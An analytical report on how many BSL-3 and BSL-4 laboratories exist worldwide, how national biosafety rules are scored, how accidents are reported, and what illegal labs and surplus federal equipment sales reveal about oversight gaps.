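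The new scorecard has 41 measures worth 48 points: 20 for biosafety (preventing accidental infection and release), 18 for biosecurity (preventing theft and deliberate misuse), and 10 for oversight of dual-use research (peaceful research whose results could be used to cause harm). Most measures give no partial credit. A country gets the point if the researchers can find a relevant national law or regulation in public sources, and voluntary guidance generally doesn't count.

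| Field | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety | 21 | 2 | 4 |
| Biosecurity | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Dual-use research | 1 | 2 | 24 |
| Overall | 7 | 15 | 5 |

Canada scored highest with 46 points, followed by the United States with 42. Canada was also the only country to score high on dual-use research. India and the Philippines had the lowest scores along with Côte d'Ivoire, Gabon and Saudi Arabia: 11 each for the first two, then five, four and three. Gabon already had a working BSL-4 laboratory but, on this scoring, no national biosafety law. Only France and the United States had a rule on screening orders for synthetic DNA, the rarest of the biosecurity measures.

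The United States received 19 of the 20 biosafety points and lost the other because no national body oversees biosafety. It got full marks for biosafety legislation, training, pathogen inventories and incident reporting, but most of these duties bind only holders of select agents. Because the scoring is all-or-nothing, the country's score would be the same no matter how many laboratories these duties left out. So although the scorecard is good at identifying countries with no rules, it is poor at identifying rules that cover only some laboratories.

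The King's College London researchers also caution that the scores do not measure compliance or enforcement. As a rough substitute, they ranked the 27 countries on quality of government and on stability, using indexes from the World Bank, Transparency International and others. Of the 51 operating laboratories, 39 were in countries that scored 50 or more out of 100 on governance, compared with eight of the 18 planned or unfinished ones. These rankings compare the 27 countries only with each other, so a low score does not mean that a country is badly governed or unstable by world standards. The United States, for example, scored 35 on stability.

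### Should countries without a BSL-4 laboratory build one?

Dangerous viruses often emerge far from the laboratories equipped to study them. During the West African Ebola epidemic, which killed more than 11,000 people, Kurth, a scientist at a BSL-4 laboratory in Berlin, spent four weeks in Guinea testing blood samples every day, according to the South China Morning Post. In 2023 Africa had two operating BSL-4 laboratories, in Gabon and South Africa, and South America had none. To grow such a virus or test a drug against it, scientists elsewhere on those continents need access to another country's laboratory and permission to ship samples there.

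*Diagnosis of zoonoses* (Berger and Garbuglia, 2022) treats national laboratory capacity as part of preparing for the next outbreak. But research that depends on growing the virus is a stronger argument for BSL-4 than diagnosis, since laboratories can do much of their diagnostic work without live virus, as the Richmond example showed.

Money is one difficulty. Kurth estimated that the Berlin laboratory cost up to €20 million to build. By some estimates, yearly running costs can reach 10 per cent of the construction cost, which would be up to €2 million for a laboratory like Berlin's. A donor who pays for the building may not pay to maintain it. Garbuglia and colleagues warn that shortages of money and oversight can leave a new facility below minimum safety standards.

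The other difficulty is weak law, though the newcomers differ a good deal. Seven countries seem to have been waiting for their first BSL-4 laboratory in 2023. Of these, Côte d'Ivoire, the Philippines and Saudi Arabia had low overall scores, while Brazil, Kazakhstan, Singapore and Spain were in the middle group, alongside Germany and Switzerland. India, which had the largest building programme, also scored low, but it already had a BSL-4 laboratory. King's College London does not recommend stopping construction, and points out that these countries still have time to strengthen their laws before the laboratories open. Requiring them to do so seems a sensible condition for any donor to set.

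### Why other counts disagree

Garbuglia and colleagues compare the project's count of 69 laboratories with two others. WHO had reported 43 worldwide, and in 2025 Muluneh and colleagues counted 110 in 34 countries.

Operating status accounts for some of the disagreement. WHO's 43 is much closer to the 51 laboratories that were open in 2023 than to the 69. Counting only open laboratories also nearly resolves an older disagreement about the United States, which Garbuglia and colleagues describe as a matter of concern. They cite 12 BSL-4 laboratories from FAS and five from GAO for 2008, and 11 from Gronvall and colleagues for 2007. The FAS figure included three laboratories under construction and two of unconfirmed status, and the Gronvall figure included four under construction. Excluding these leaves seven in each count. The five in GAO's table were registered organisations, not laboratories.

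The unit of counting matters even more for the figure of 110, as CDC's six laboratories in two buildings suggest. Global BioLabs seems to count whole facilities, since it treated all 3,000 square metres at Wuhan as one laboratory. If the 51 operating facilities averaged a little over two laboratories each, a count of separate laboratories would reach 110 without any new sites. The same ambiguity could lower the count in an older list, which gives Porton Down in England one line though two government organisations had laboratories there.

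However, counting rooms cannot increase the number of countries, and Muluneh and colleagues count seven more countries than Global BioLabs, even when its planned laboratories are included. A difference in definitions is the likelier explanation, since one survey might count a veterinary laboratory with almost all the features of BSL-4 and another might not. Kyrgyzstan may be an example. Garbuglia and colleagues write that it established a BSL-4 laboratory with Canadian support, but it is not among the 27 countries on the Global BioLabs list.

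Much of the difference between the two counts is in Europe. Muluneh and colleagues placed 46 per cent of their 110 laboratories, or about 51, in WHO's European Region, while Global BioLabs counted 26 in Europe. WHO's region also includes Central Asia, but Global BioLabs had identified very few laboratories there. Nobody appears to have compared the two lists name by name. Until someone does, Global BioLabs' worldwide count of 51 is the safer figure for operating facilities, and 110 is better treated as an upper estimate based on a looser or finer definition.

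### What a public search can miss

Outsiders can list most BSL-4 laboratories because buildings this expensive are hard to hide, and some attract local opposition. *Requirements for and Challenges Associated with BSL-4 Labs (Plenary Session)*, a National Academies workshop report, includes a table of laboratories that communities had prevented from operating at BSL-4.

Koblentz told Congress that the existence of BSL-4 laboratories is not secret and that nearly all of them have websites. This is reassuring but partly circular, because a project that searches websites will mostly find laboratories that have them. The list includes 13 defence laboratories, so open sources can reveal some military sites, but these are ones that governments acknowledge. A government that wanted to conceal another would presumably keep it off the web and out of the scientific literature.

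Researchers could independently check the map against government declarations if more countries published them. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to exchange these declarations each year, including information about their BSL-4 laboratories. Between 78 and 92 countries submitted them each year from 2017 to 2021, but only 35 to 40 per cent of those countries made them public. Of the 20 countries with operating BSL-4 laboratories that submit declarations, nine publish them. Even if the rest did too, a state running a secret weapons programme would still have a strong reason to omit it from its declaration.

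Ambiguous or outdated labels also cause errors. A survey could reasonably list NIH's Bethesda laboratory, for example, as either BSL-4 or BSL-3+. A website may still describe a suite as BSL-4 after its owner has stopped using it that way. The project can ask the laboratory, but it has to rely on a truthful reply because nobody from the project inspects the room. Outsiders also can't easily follow the laboratories' work, since only 45 per cent of operating BSL-4 laboratories link to their publications on their websites.

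These weaknesses are tolerable when the list has a few dozen entries and experts who know the field can check it for omissions. The approach does not extend easily to BSL-3 laboratories. An earlier FAS map included some of them, but FAS dropped them from the new version because there were "many thousands" worldwide.

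## Estimates of how many BSL-3 laboratories exist

Nobody knows how many BSL-3 laboratories exist in the United States or worldwide, but three studies have tried to count them. In 2018 one researcher found more than 3,204 high-containment laboratories, nearly all of them BSL-3. In 2022 a search of scientific papers identified about 435 institutions with a BSL-3 laboratory, and in 2025 another group counted 3,515 laboratories. The two larger totals depend heavily on a figure for the United States that, in at least one of them, is almost certainly just the number of registered laboratories.

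### Why they are hard to list

BSL-3 laboratories are cheaper and less conspicuous than BSL-4 ones, and many are inside hospitals or universities. Some exist only to diagnose tuberculosis. According to Chatham House's *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches*, the category includes many clinical diagnostic laboratories as well as large research laboratories that experiment on wild animals.

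A government may not have a single list of the BSL-3 laboratories it funds. In India, separate departments built BSL-3 laboratories for human, animal, wildlife and environmental health, according to *A framework for evaluating biosafety and biosecurity in national network*. The government has since linked laboratories from all four sectors in a national network, and two leading institutes have trained 22 of these laboratories to test samples from any sector.

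It is also unclear which laboratories to count. A BSL-3 suite that its owner runs at BSL-2 would appear in a survey of buildings but not in one of working practices. Terminology varies too. Garbuglia and colleagues mention that Australia certifies "PC3" facilities, and the World Health Organization moved away from numbered biosafety levels in the 2020 edition of its manual. *The global proliferation of high-containment biological laboratories* (Peters, 2018) reported that Ukraine had three laboratories with BSL-3 certification, but 402 with permission to work with pathogens in the second of the country's own hazard groups. Other countries may handle some of those pathogens at BSL-3.

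### Searching scientific papers

Schuerger, Abdulla and Puglisi (2022), in *Mapping Biosafety Level-3 Laboratories by Publications*, looked for BSL-3 laboratories in scientific papers. They did the study at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

The researchers started with about two million English-language articles from 2006 to 2021 in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers run by the US National Library of Medicine. They used a program to search the title, abstract and full text of each article for "BSL-3" and variants of "biosafety level 3". Because a paper may mention BSL-3 even if its authors didn't work in such a laboratory, the researchers then looked for a statement of whose laboratory had done the work and read the methods to confirm it. They also recorded where each institution was. They preferred missing some laboratories to listing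 any wrongly.

The search found institutions in 58 countries and territories. The appendix lists only 57, apparently because it leaves out Russia, where the text reports four institutions. The United States had 148 and China 69, together half of the total. Only six other countries had more than ten, and 23 had one. The American institutions included federal research centres, universities and companies, while the Chinese ones were mostly state laboratories, military hospitals and universities with close ties to the central government.

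Schuerger and colleagues attribute the high American number mainly to federal grants, which require scientists to publish, often with detailed methods. American laboratories are therefore easier to find through publications than those whose funders have no such rule, so the figures are a poor guide to each country's share of the world's laboratories.

The method's largest gap is laboratories that do not publish. National reference laboratories and hospital diagnostic laboratories identify infections for doctors and health officials, and they seldom write papers. Schuerger and colleagues give examples of such laboratories that the US government or the World Bank supported in Kyrgyzstan, Zambia, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia. Kyrgyzstan, Georgia and Ethiopia do not appear in the study's results. The search also misses companies that keep their results private, and papers that are in other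 languages, are outside the archive or do not state the containment level.

The study's search terms probably missed some laboratories as well. British scientists usually write "containment level 3", which the terms would not match. This may be why the study found only five institutions in the United Kingdom, fewer than in Belgium. As printed, one of the two search patterns also requires a space or hyphen between "bio" and "safety", so it would miss papers that use the usual spelling, "biosafety level 3", without the abbreviation. This may only be a misprint.

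Brazil offers a rough check on how much the search missed. The study found five institutions there. In *The Role of BSL-3 Laboratories in Pandemic Preparedness*, Vinhas, Oliveira and colleagues (2025) describe 12 laboratories built under a health ministry plan begun in 2002, and give a recent national total of 13. They suggest that the laboratories published little because they switched to diagnosis during the COVID-19 pandemic, but that can explain only the last two years of a 16-year search. A likelier reason is that the ministry built the 12 mainly to diagnose tuberculosis. The five institutions could also contain more than five of the laboratories, and nobody has matched the two lists by name.

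In the United States, the search results can be compared with the select agent register, which also counts organisations. CDC alone had 242 registered organisations with BSL-3 laboratories in 2008, but the search found only 148 institutions of any kind over 16 years. It therefore missed at least 94 registered organisations, unless some had stopped their BSL-3 work before the search period or appear under another name. Some of the 148 may be unregistered, in which case the search missed even more.

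### An earlier count, country by country

Peters collected whatever figures governments, laboratories and earlier researchers had published for each country. The resulting list covers 86 states and more than 3,204 laboratories, including BSL-4 laboratories. Peters warns that it is certain to be incomplete. The entries also vary in quality, from official totals to "probably a few" or "at least 1".

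The table compares the two studies for nine countries.

| Country | Institutions with a BSL-3 laboratory (Schuerger and colleagues) | BSL-3 laboratories (Peters) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 148 | 1,643 |
| China | 69 | about 30 |
| India | 18 | about 6 |
| Germany | 17 | at least 97 |
| Japan | 12 | about 200 |
| Sweden | 7 | 40 |
| United Kingdom | 5 | about 600 |
| Brazil | 5 | 20 |
| Australia | 3 | more than 40 |

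The last column is smaller than the other for China and India, although it should be larger because an institution can have many laboratories (one Canadian facility had more than 30). Peters counted only certified laboratories in China, and both countries may have built more after Peters's sources appeared. But the last column is larger for some countries and smaller for others, so neither list contains the other.

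The British figure shows that a search of papers can miss many laboratories. Of the roughly 600 laboratories, the National Health Service ran about 170, research institutes and universities about 150 each, and private companies about 75. However, Peters notes that other estimates for the United Kingdom are lower.

Peters's American figure, 1,643, is for 2008 and equals the number of BSL-3 laboratories on the CDC and APHIS registers that year (1,362 and 281) added together. It is therefore almost certainly a count of registered laboratories, even though Peters says elsewhere in the paper that registration leaves out some laboratories, such as those working on tuberculosis. The American figure makes up just over half of the world total. Peters's count is still useful for some other countries, but it cannot be used to estimate how many American laboratories are unregistered.

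### The figure of 3,515

Muluneh and colleagues published the largest count in the *Journal of Public Health* in 2025. According to Garbuglia and colleagues, the count was 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries, 47.1 per cent of them in the United States.

Global Research's *Study Finds 3,625 High-Containment Biolabs Worldwide* (2026) reports more of the study's figures. The article advocates a worldwide moratorium on gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities, so its interpretations need caution. Its figures match those of Garbuglia and colleagues where the two overlap. It reports that 17.2 per cent of the laboratories are in the United Kingdom, and that detailed information on location and pathogens was publicly available for only 955 laboratories, or 27 per cent.

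For many of the other 73 per cent of laboratories, the researchers may have had only a national total and no list of names to look up. The article's headline describes all of the 73 per cent as not disclosing this information, which makes it sound as if they refused.

Some of the same researchers have also mapped veterinary laboratories. In *Mapping Veterinary Microbiology Laboratories in the World for Enhanced Infectious Disease Surveillance*, Sims, Goshu Muluneh and colleagues (2025) searched for phrases such as "animal containment laboratory" and copied coordinates from Google Maps by hand. They describe the results as preliminary. This method can find only laboratories that have a name and some public presence, but Muluneh and colleagues may have reached 3,515 by a different method.

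Muluneh and colleagues also found no guidelines for dual-use research in 91.6 per cent of countries with a BSL-3 laboratory. Global Research gives the numbers as 131 of 143 countries, so this part of the analysis seems to omit six of the 149, perhaps for lack of information. The result is believable, because nearly all the countries that Global BioLabs assessed also scored low on this, even though they are mostly richer and have more developed rules. Garbuglia and colleagues report that 32 of 34 African countries with a BSL-3 laboratory lack biosafety regulations, legislation or compulsory training.

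### Is the American figure independent?

Of 3,515 laboratories, 47.1 per cent is about 1,656, only 13 more than the 1,643 on the federal registers in 2008. The British share is about 605, close to Peters's figure of about 600.

Such close agreement is a reason for doubt here, although it would normally make two independent measurements more believable. A new count of all American BSL-3 laboratories should have included unregistered ones and reflected any openings and closures after 2008. To match the 17-year-old register, it would also have had to divide suites of rooms into laboratories in the same way as the organisations that filled in the registration forms. It would be quite a coincidence for such a count to come within one per cent of the register, and for the British figure to come just as close to Peters's.

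Detailed information is available for only 955 laboratories. Even if all of them were American, about 700 American laboratories would have no such details. This is further evidence that a large part of the American figure probably came from a published total, not from a list of individual laboratories.

The most likely explanation is that Muluneh and colleagues started with Peters's figures, or with the registrations behind them, and added a few laboratories they found themselves. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since neither Garbuglia and colleagues nor Global Research describes where the American count came from.

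If the count did come from the registers, it cannot measure how many laboratories are unregistered. The 47.1 per cent figure would also be misleading, because it would compare an official register in one country with whatever researchers could find in most of the others. The United States' true share of the world's BSL-3 laboratories might be smaller than the study suggests, because other countries' totals are less complete, or just as easily larger, because the US count omits unregistered laboratories.

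No other American count fills the gap. A 2015 *USA Today* investigation, cited by Schuerger and colleagues, found just over 200 BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories. That is far fewer than the registers contained, though the newspaper may have found some that were missing from them.

### Estimating what every list misses

Comparing two incomplete lists can give a better estimate than adding up their entries. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and check what proportion of a second catch is marked.

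For laboratories, one list could come from a search of papers and another from the firms that test air filters and safety cabinets, since a working BSL-3 laboratory needs these checks whether or not it publishes. As an invented example, suppose that in one state the search finds 120 laboratories, the testing firms serve 80, and 32 are on both lists. The search has found 32 of the 80 customers, or 40 per cent. If it has also found 40 per cent of all the laboratories in the state, the total is 120 ÷ 0.4 = 300.

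In general, if the first list has *A* laboratories, the second has *B*, and *C* are on both, the estimated total is *A* × *B* ÷ *C*. In the example, the two lists together contain 168 different laboratories, so about 132 are on neither. With numbers this small, chance alone could easily move the estimate by 65 in either direction.

The calculation assumes that being on one list does not change a laboratory's chance of being on the other, which is often false. Large university laboratories, for example, publish a lot and may also be the testing firms' best customers. If this raised the overlap from 32 to 48, the estimate would fall to 200, even though the state still had 300 laboratories. If the lists instead tended to cover different kinds of laboratory and only 16 were on both, the estimate would rise to 600.

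The published lists of countries show that the error can be large. Schuerger and colleagues found BSL-3 institutions in 58 countries and territories, Peters listed 86, and 48 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 104, but Muluneh and colleagues counted 149. Some of the difference may come from countries that built their first BSL-3 laboratory after 2018, and some from looser definitions. Another likely reason is that countries that publish a lot about their science were more likely to appear on both earlier lists. A country whose only BSL-3 laboratory tests for tuberculosis could easily be missing from both.

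Poor matching also distorts the result. If one list gives a laboratory's university and the other gives its building on the campus, a careless comparison will count it as two laboratories, which lowers the overlap and raises the estimate. The lists also need to cover the same period and use the same definition. The method cannot account for laboratories that have no chance of appearing on either list, so the estimate in the example would leave out a company that publishes nothing and tests its own filters.

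A third list lets researchers check whether some lists tend to include the same laboratories. Researchers can also make separate estimates for universities, hospitals and companies, so that good records for one group do not mask poor records for another. To check these estimates, they could randomly sample several hundred hospitals, universities and biotechnology companies from business records and ask each whether it has a BSL-3 laboratory.

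The United States has two lists that could be matched to estimate how many institutions have BSL-3 laboratories: the select agent register and the 148 institutions CSET found by searching papers. CDC and APHIS would probably have to do the matching themselves, because federal law protects registration records from public-records requests. They could calculate what share of registered organisations with BSL-3 laboratories CSET's search found, and use it to estimate the total. The estimate would be sound only if unregistered institutions were as easy to find through their papers as registered ones. Diagnostic laboratories publish less, which would make the estimate too low, but Schuerger and colleagues note that laboratories working with select agents might not publish, which would make it too high.

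## What accidents and illegal laboratories show about the uncounted ones

The missing count would matter less if unregistered laboratories were as safe as registered ones, but nobody knows whether they are, because nobody has figures for how many unregistered laboratories exist or how many accidents they have had. The best-documented accidents happened at laboratories that some authority already knew about, and the illegal laboratories in the news since 2023 were not high-containment, so neither group settles the question.

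### Four incidents at known laboratories

In 2009 GAO examined four incidents in detail. The deadliest was the mailing of anthrax letters in 2001. In August 2008 the FBI alleged that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases in Maryland, had carried out the attacks alone. Ivins had died of a drug overdose the week before, so no court tested the allegation.

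If the FBI was right, the spores came from a laboratory that the government owned and knew well. Ivins had worked there for 28 years, had a security clearance, and advised the FBI early in its investigation. Seven months after the letters, an Army inspection found anthrax outside the secure area, lax safety procedures, and exposures that staff had not properly reported.

The select agent program had little power over the institute in 2001, because it regulated only transfers. But today's rules could not rule out a repeat. GAO concluded that no available technology can keep a complete inventory of something that multiplies, so a laboratory cannot prove that nobody has taken a trace of a culture. In 2024 the program received nine reports of losses and none of theft. Eight of the losses were record-keeping problems, and in the ninth case the organisation later recovered the missing material.

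The second incident began in February 2006, when a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis while cleaning equipment after an experiment. Brucellosis is a bacterial disease that causes fever and fatigue and, in severe cases, infects the nervous system. The worker normally studied tuberculosis in a laboratory without select agents. She had no approval to work with the brucellosis bacterium and no specific training in handling it. CDC inspectors made a routine visit 13 days after the accident and did not notice that it had happened. She fell ill more than six weeks after the accident, and her doctor at first diagnosed flu. About two months passed before a state laboratory confirmed the infection.

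The law required the university to tell CDC immediately, but it did not. A year later, a watchdog group found the case in papers obtained under Texas's freedom of information law. CDC's inspectors then found records suggesting that several other workers had been exposed to Q fever, another listed disease. CDC suspended all the university's select agent work, and in 2008 the university agreed to pay a $1 million fine, the largest in the program's history at that point. University officials still argued that raised antibodies did not count as an exposure unless the worker had symptoms, and they stopped reporting such cases, which CDC considered a violation.

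If the same worker had caught tuberculosis in her usual laboratory, the university would not have had to report it to the select agent program, because tuberculosis is not on the program's list. Yet tuberculosis spreads between people through coughing, while brucellosis rarely spreads between people.

The third case was a series of faults at CDC's own campus in Atlanta. In June 2007 lightning knocked out the power to a new BSL-4 building. The backup generators could not supply it, because construction workers had cut a grounding cable without anyone at CDC noticing. The fans that keep air from leaking out of the laboratory stopped, and staff took about an hour to restore power. In July 2008 a bird flew into a transformer and cut the power to buildings with BSL-3 laboratories. One generator failed, the rest of the backup system failed with it, and the fans stopped again.

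The new BSL-4 building was a partial exception to the pattern of oversight. CDC was still preparing it for use, so it contained no live agents and was not yet registered. The select agent program therefore took no action over the 2007 failure.

The last incident was in Britain, where foot-and-mouth disease, a highly infectious disease of livestock, broke out in August 2007 on farms near Pirbright in southern England. A research institute and the company Merial both worked with the live virus there, which required a government licence. Investigators found cracked and leaking drains. They suspected that contaminated waste water had seeped into the soil and that vehicles had carried the virus off the site in mud, but they could not be certain of the cause. Disagreement over who was responsible for maintaining a key pipe may have contributed.

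These cases show that accidents can happen even in laboratories that are licensed and inspected. They don't show whether laboratories outside oversight do better or worse. GAO chose the cases partly because plenty of information about them was available, which favours laboratories under oversight, since inspectors and investigators create the records that auditors use. GAO declined to generalise from the four cases to other laboratories, and it judged the overall safety record of high-containment laboratories to be good.

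The Texas case does show one benefit of oversight. An inspection had missed the infection and the university had not disclosed it, but once the case became known, CDC could examine other records, stop the work and refer the university for a fine. The select agent rules allow none of these steps at a laboratory without listed agents.

### Who has to report an accident

The number of reported accidents depends heavily on who has to report and what they think counts. The health and agriculture departments, HHS and USDA, told Congress they had received 83 reports of theft, loss or release between February 2003 and December 2006. After investigating, they confirmed five releases. The Texas A&M infection happened during that period but could not have been among the 83, because the university didn't report it until 2007.

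Registered organisations reported 83 releases in 2024. They had probably started to report smaller incidents, since registered laboratories are unlikely to have become several times more dangerous. CDC and APHIS issued guidance on possible exposures in January 2008, after the Texas case.

Unregistered organisations also report releases to the Federal Select Agent Program. The 2018 figures come from a government report published by the legal activist group Judicial Watch, and the 2020 figures come from the program's report to Congress (2022).

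| Year | Reports of release | From registered organisations | From unregistered organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 193 | 66 | 127 |
| 2020 | 158 | 69 | 89 |
| 2024 | 273 | 83 | 190 |

Unregistered organisations filed more than half of the reports in all three years. In 2024, they accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment after a release. These figures initially appear to be strong evidence that laboratories outside the program are less safe.

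But most of these reports probably come from hospital and other diagnostic laboratories, not from unregistered BSL-3 laboratories. A technician may handle a patient's sample on an open bench and learn only days later that it contained a listed agent. The laboratory must then report the exposure, even though it never intended to work with the agent. Anyone who was near the bench may need a medical check, which helps explain why the unregistered organisations averaged between four and five people per report.

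Registered laboratories know what they are handling and must report an escape from the primary barriers even if nobody is exposed. Judging from the 2024 figures, only 41 of their 83 releases involved an exposure, compared with all 190 at unregistered organisations. The two columns therefore mostly compare planned work on known agents with unexpected discoveries of agents in patients' samples.

The reports also cannot be used to calculate an accident rate for diagnostic laboratories, because the laboratory where an exposure occurs may not be the one that reports identifying the agent. A hospital may send a suspicious sample to a registered laboratory, which then identifies the agent and files that report. The case would add an exposure to the unregistered total but not an identification. Unregistered laboratories filed roughly 360 of the 1,484 reports in 2024 of a listed agent identified in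 a sample. Dividing the 190 exposures by 360 would suggest an exposure in about half of all cases, but the 360 does not include identifications that registered laboratories made from hospital samples.

A private BSL-3 laboratory that works only on unlisted agents would not normally appear in any of these figures, though other rules might require it to report an infection. NIH requires institutions that follow its Guidelines to report significant accidents in research the Guidelines cover, and OSHA requires private employers to report a work-related death or hospital admission. But an infection with an unmodified microbe could easily go unreported under both rules if the worker recovers at home.

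A low number of reports from such laboratories would therefore be weak evidence that they are safe. Even registered laboratories have reasons not to report incidents. The studies GAO reviewed mentioned embarrassment, fear of punishment, unclear procedures, and having to go through several managers to reach the biosafety office. Workers may not realise that they caught an infection at work, and institutions may worry about bad publicity or losing a grant. Experts told the auditors that many incidents probably go unrecorded because nobody is seriously hurt. Unregistered laboratories have most of the same reasons not to report, and they don't face the threat of a select agent fine if someone finds out.

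Reporting rules can also leave gaps when someone finds an agent that nobody knew was there. Two of the 14 security matters that the Federal Select Agent Program referred to the FBI in 2024 concerned listed agents found outside registered space or missing from the inventory. A rule proposed that January (Federal Register, 2024) included new requirements to report discoveries of select agents and toxins. These requirements help when a laboratory finds a listed agent in an old freezer, but not when it finds something dangerous that is not on the list.

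The Federal Select Agent Program reports that, since 2003, no laboratory worker has died and no member of the public has fallen ill because of work with select agents in regulated laboratories. Nobody collects the information needed to make a similar statement about unregistered laboratories.

Unregistered laboratories could be more or less safe than registered ones. They do not handle the listed agents, which include some of the most lethal, and many belong to universities that have biosafety committees and follow the federal manual. Others may have no outside checks. Unregistered laboratories probably vary more in safety than registered ones, with the best about as safe and the worst considerably less safe, though this is a guess based on the rules rather than on accident data.

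### The dispute over total risk

In 2013 GAO wrote that increasing the number of laboratories "necessarily increases the aggregate national risk". The White House science office, OSTP, disagreed that the expansion had increased risk. GAO replied that every laboratory has some chance of an accident, even if modern equipment makes that chance small, so each new one adds to the national risk. GAO did not claim to know how large the increase was.

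Suppose that every laboratory has a 0.2 per cent chance of a serious accident each year. This figure is invented, and serious accidents are much rarer than the minor exposures that registered laboratories report. The expected number of serious accidents each year is the number of laboratories multiplied by this chance.

If each laboratory has a 0.2 per cent chance of an accident each year, the 415 BSL-3 laboratories registered with CDC in 2004 would have about 0.8 expected accidents a year, and the 1,362 registered by 2008 would have about 2.7. To bring the total back to its 2004 level, the chance at each laboratory would have to fall to about 0.06 per cent, a cut of more than two-thirds.

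Under the same assumptions, and if accidents at different laboratories are independent, the chance of at least one accident somewhere in the country in a given year rises from 56 to 93 per cent. Accidents are not fully independent, since one power failure can affect several laboratories on the same campus, as happened in Atlanta, but this does not change the expected number of accidents.

GAO's argument is sound if the existing laboratories stay as they are. Suppose each of the 947 additional laboratories had a 0.05 per cent chance of an accident per year, a quarter of the chance at an old one. Together they would still add almost half an expected accident a year, for a total of about 1.3. New laboratories can reduce the total only if they make the old ones safer or replace them, for example by taking over risky work from a crowded building. With these figures, the chance at each of the 415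 older laboratories would have to fall by more than half, to below 0.09 per cent, for the total to fall below its starting point.

OSTP could therefore have been right, but it would have needed evidence of a large improvement at existing laboratories. GAO reported that OSTP disagreed but not why, so it is unclear whether officials had such evidence or simply thought the added risk too small to matter. GAO was right that an extra laboratory adds risk when nothing else changes, but "necessarily" was too strong for an expansion in which safety standards might also have changed.

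The register is also a poor guide to the expansion, because existing laboratories joined it during those years and it omits unregistered ones. If 500 unregistered laboratories each had the same 0.2 per cent annual chance of an accident, they would add one expected accident a year, and 3,000 would add six. Even someone who knew the accident rate exactly could not work out the national total without knowing the number of laboratories.

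Nobody knows the accident rate either, and a single laboratory's record is little help in estimating it. A laboratory with a 0.2 per cent chance of a serious accident each year has a 96 per cent chance of going 20 years without one. If the yearly chance were 1 per cent, it would still have about an 82 per cent chance of doing so. Distinguishing between these rates requires records from hundreds of laboratories over many years, including those that had no accidents.

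A full estimate would also have to consider how much harm each accident could do. An infection with a new influenza virus could do much more harm than a spill of a microbe that barely spreads between people. The select agent rules require each registered organisation to assess the risks of its own laboratories, but GAO found that neither CDC nor the Department of Agriculture was responsible for assessing the combined risk, even for the laboratories registered with them.

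### Reedley and Las Vegas

Illegal laboratories show how the authorities find a place that nobody has told them about. In December 2022, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, a small city in California, noticed a garden hose running through the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside was an unlicensed medical test kit business with freezers of biological material and nearly 1,000 laboratory mice. The case became national news in the summer of 2023.

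CDC staff inspected the warehouse in May 2023. They used the container labels to list at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including HIV and the virus that causes COVID-19. They found no evidence of select agents, but they did not test the samples. A House select committee criticised the CDC for not testing them, since labels are weak evidence of what containers hold, and many containers had no readable label. The committee also reported a freezer labelled "Ebola". Nobody confirmed that it had contained the virus, and local authorities had the biological material destroyed that summer.

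Local officials told the committee that they had struggled to get CDC to help. CDC disputed the committee's account and said that it had no authority to investigate the company or seize samples on its own. On either account, the case shows the difficulty of relying on a program that covers only listed agents. Once CDC had found no sign of a listed agent, it had little more to do under the select agent rules, although somebody still had to identify the material in the warehouse and remove it safely.

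In October 2023, federal agents arrested the man who ran the business. Prosecutors charged him with distributing misbranded medical devices and making false statements to the Food and Drug Administration, and in 2024 they added fraud charges over the sale of COVID-19 tests. The charges concerned the test kits, not the possession of dangerous microbes. He pleaded not guilty.

On 31 January 2026, while he was in custody awaiting trial, Las Vegas police and the FBI searched a house linked to him. They found refrigerators, laboratory equipment and containers of unidentified liquid, and sent samples to a federal laboratory. Police arrested the property's manager on a hazardous waste charge. The search showed that someone had stored suspicious material in an ordinary house, but not that the material was dangerous.

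The two sites show that a business can keep potentially infectious material in an ordinary building for months or years without any health authority noticing. In Reedley, a city employee who noticed building violations found the material. Neither site was built or run as a high-containment laboratory, so neither is evidence of how safe unregistered BSL-3 laboratories are or how many exist.

The two cases prompted bills in Congress, but a register of high-containment laboratories would probably not, by itself, have exposed either site. Someone who hides a business from the city is unlikely to enter it on a federal list. If it had covered laboratories below BSL-3, a legal duty to register could still have helped after the sites were discovered, by giving a federal agency clear grounds to enter, test the samples and take charge.

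### Surplus equipment from federal laboratories

An unregistered laboratory also needs equipment, and the federal government sells laboratory equipment it no longer needs. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (September 2026) examined how the health and agriculture departments dispose of theirs. The departments sold 1,316 pieces in fiscal years 2022 to 2025. Nine were on the Commerce Control List, which covers goods that need a licence for export to certain countries. The buyers were individuals and companies in the United States and Canada, and some appeared to be resellers.

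Federal rules required the two departments to tell the General Services Administration, which manages such sales, that the nine items were on the list, but neither did. The health department's policy omitted the requirement, and the sales system had no standard way to record the information. Neither department had assessed whether a buyer might use its old equipment to make a weapon. They had concentrated on decontaminating the equipment, which protects the next user but does not prevent deliberate misuse.

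The auditors also tested the system by using invented identities, including a fake non-profit organisation, to acquire four pieces of equipment that experts considered a possible security risk, according to *Feds sold lab equipment that exposed US to ‘severe bioterrorism threat’*, a report by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. GAO recommended that the General Services Administration create a standard way to flag controlled items, that the health department require its staff to identify them, and that both departments regularly assess the risks of resale. All three agencies generally agreed.

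Flagging the nine items would have fixed only part of the problem. The Commerce Control List restricts exports, so a flag would have warned American buyers about selling the equipment abroad but wouldn't have stopped them from using it at home. The list is also incomplete. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Watchdog Report Requested by E&C Leaders Finds Disposal of High-Risk Laboratory Equipment* (2026) notes that most of the experts GAO consulted identified 16 further types of equipment that could present a risk.

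The auditors had exposed a similar weakness two decades earlier. Between December 2002 and September 2003, they used a fictitious company to buy surplus laboratory equipment and protective clothing from the Pentagon, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Pentagon approved the company's declaration of how it would use the goods. The auditors also found that some genuine buyers had resold such equipment to customers abroad, including in Canada.

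Neither investigation showed that anyone had used government surplus to build a dangerous laboratory. Most second-hand equipment presumably goes to schools, small companies and researchers who could not afford it new. But the government is missing a chance to learn where laboratory equipment goes, because it knows who first buys its surplus but usually loses track of the equipment after a resale.

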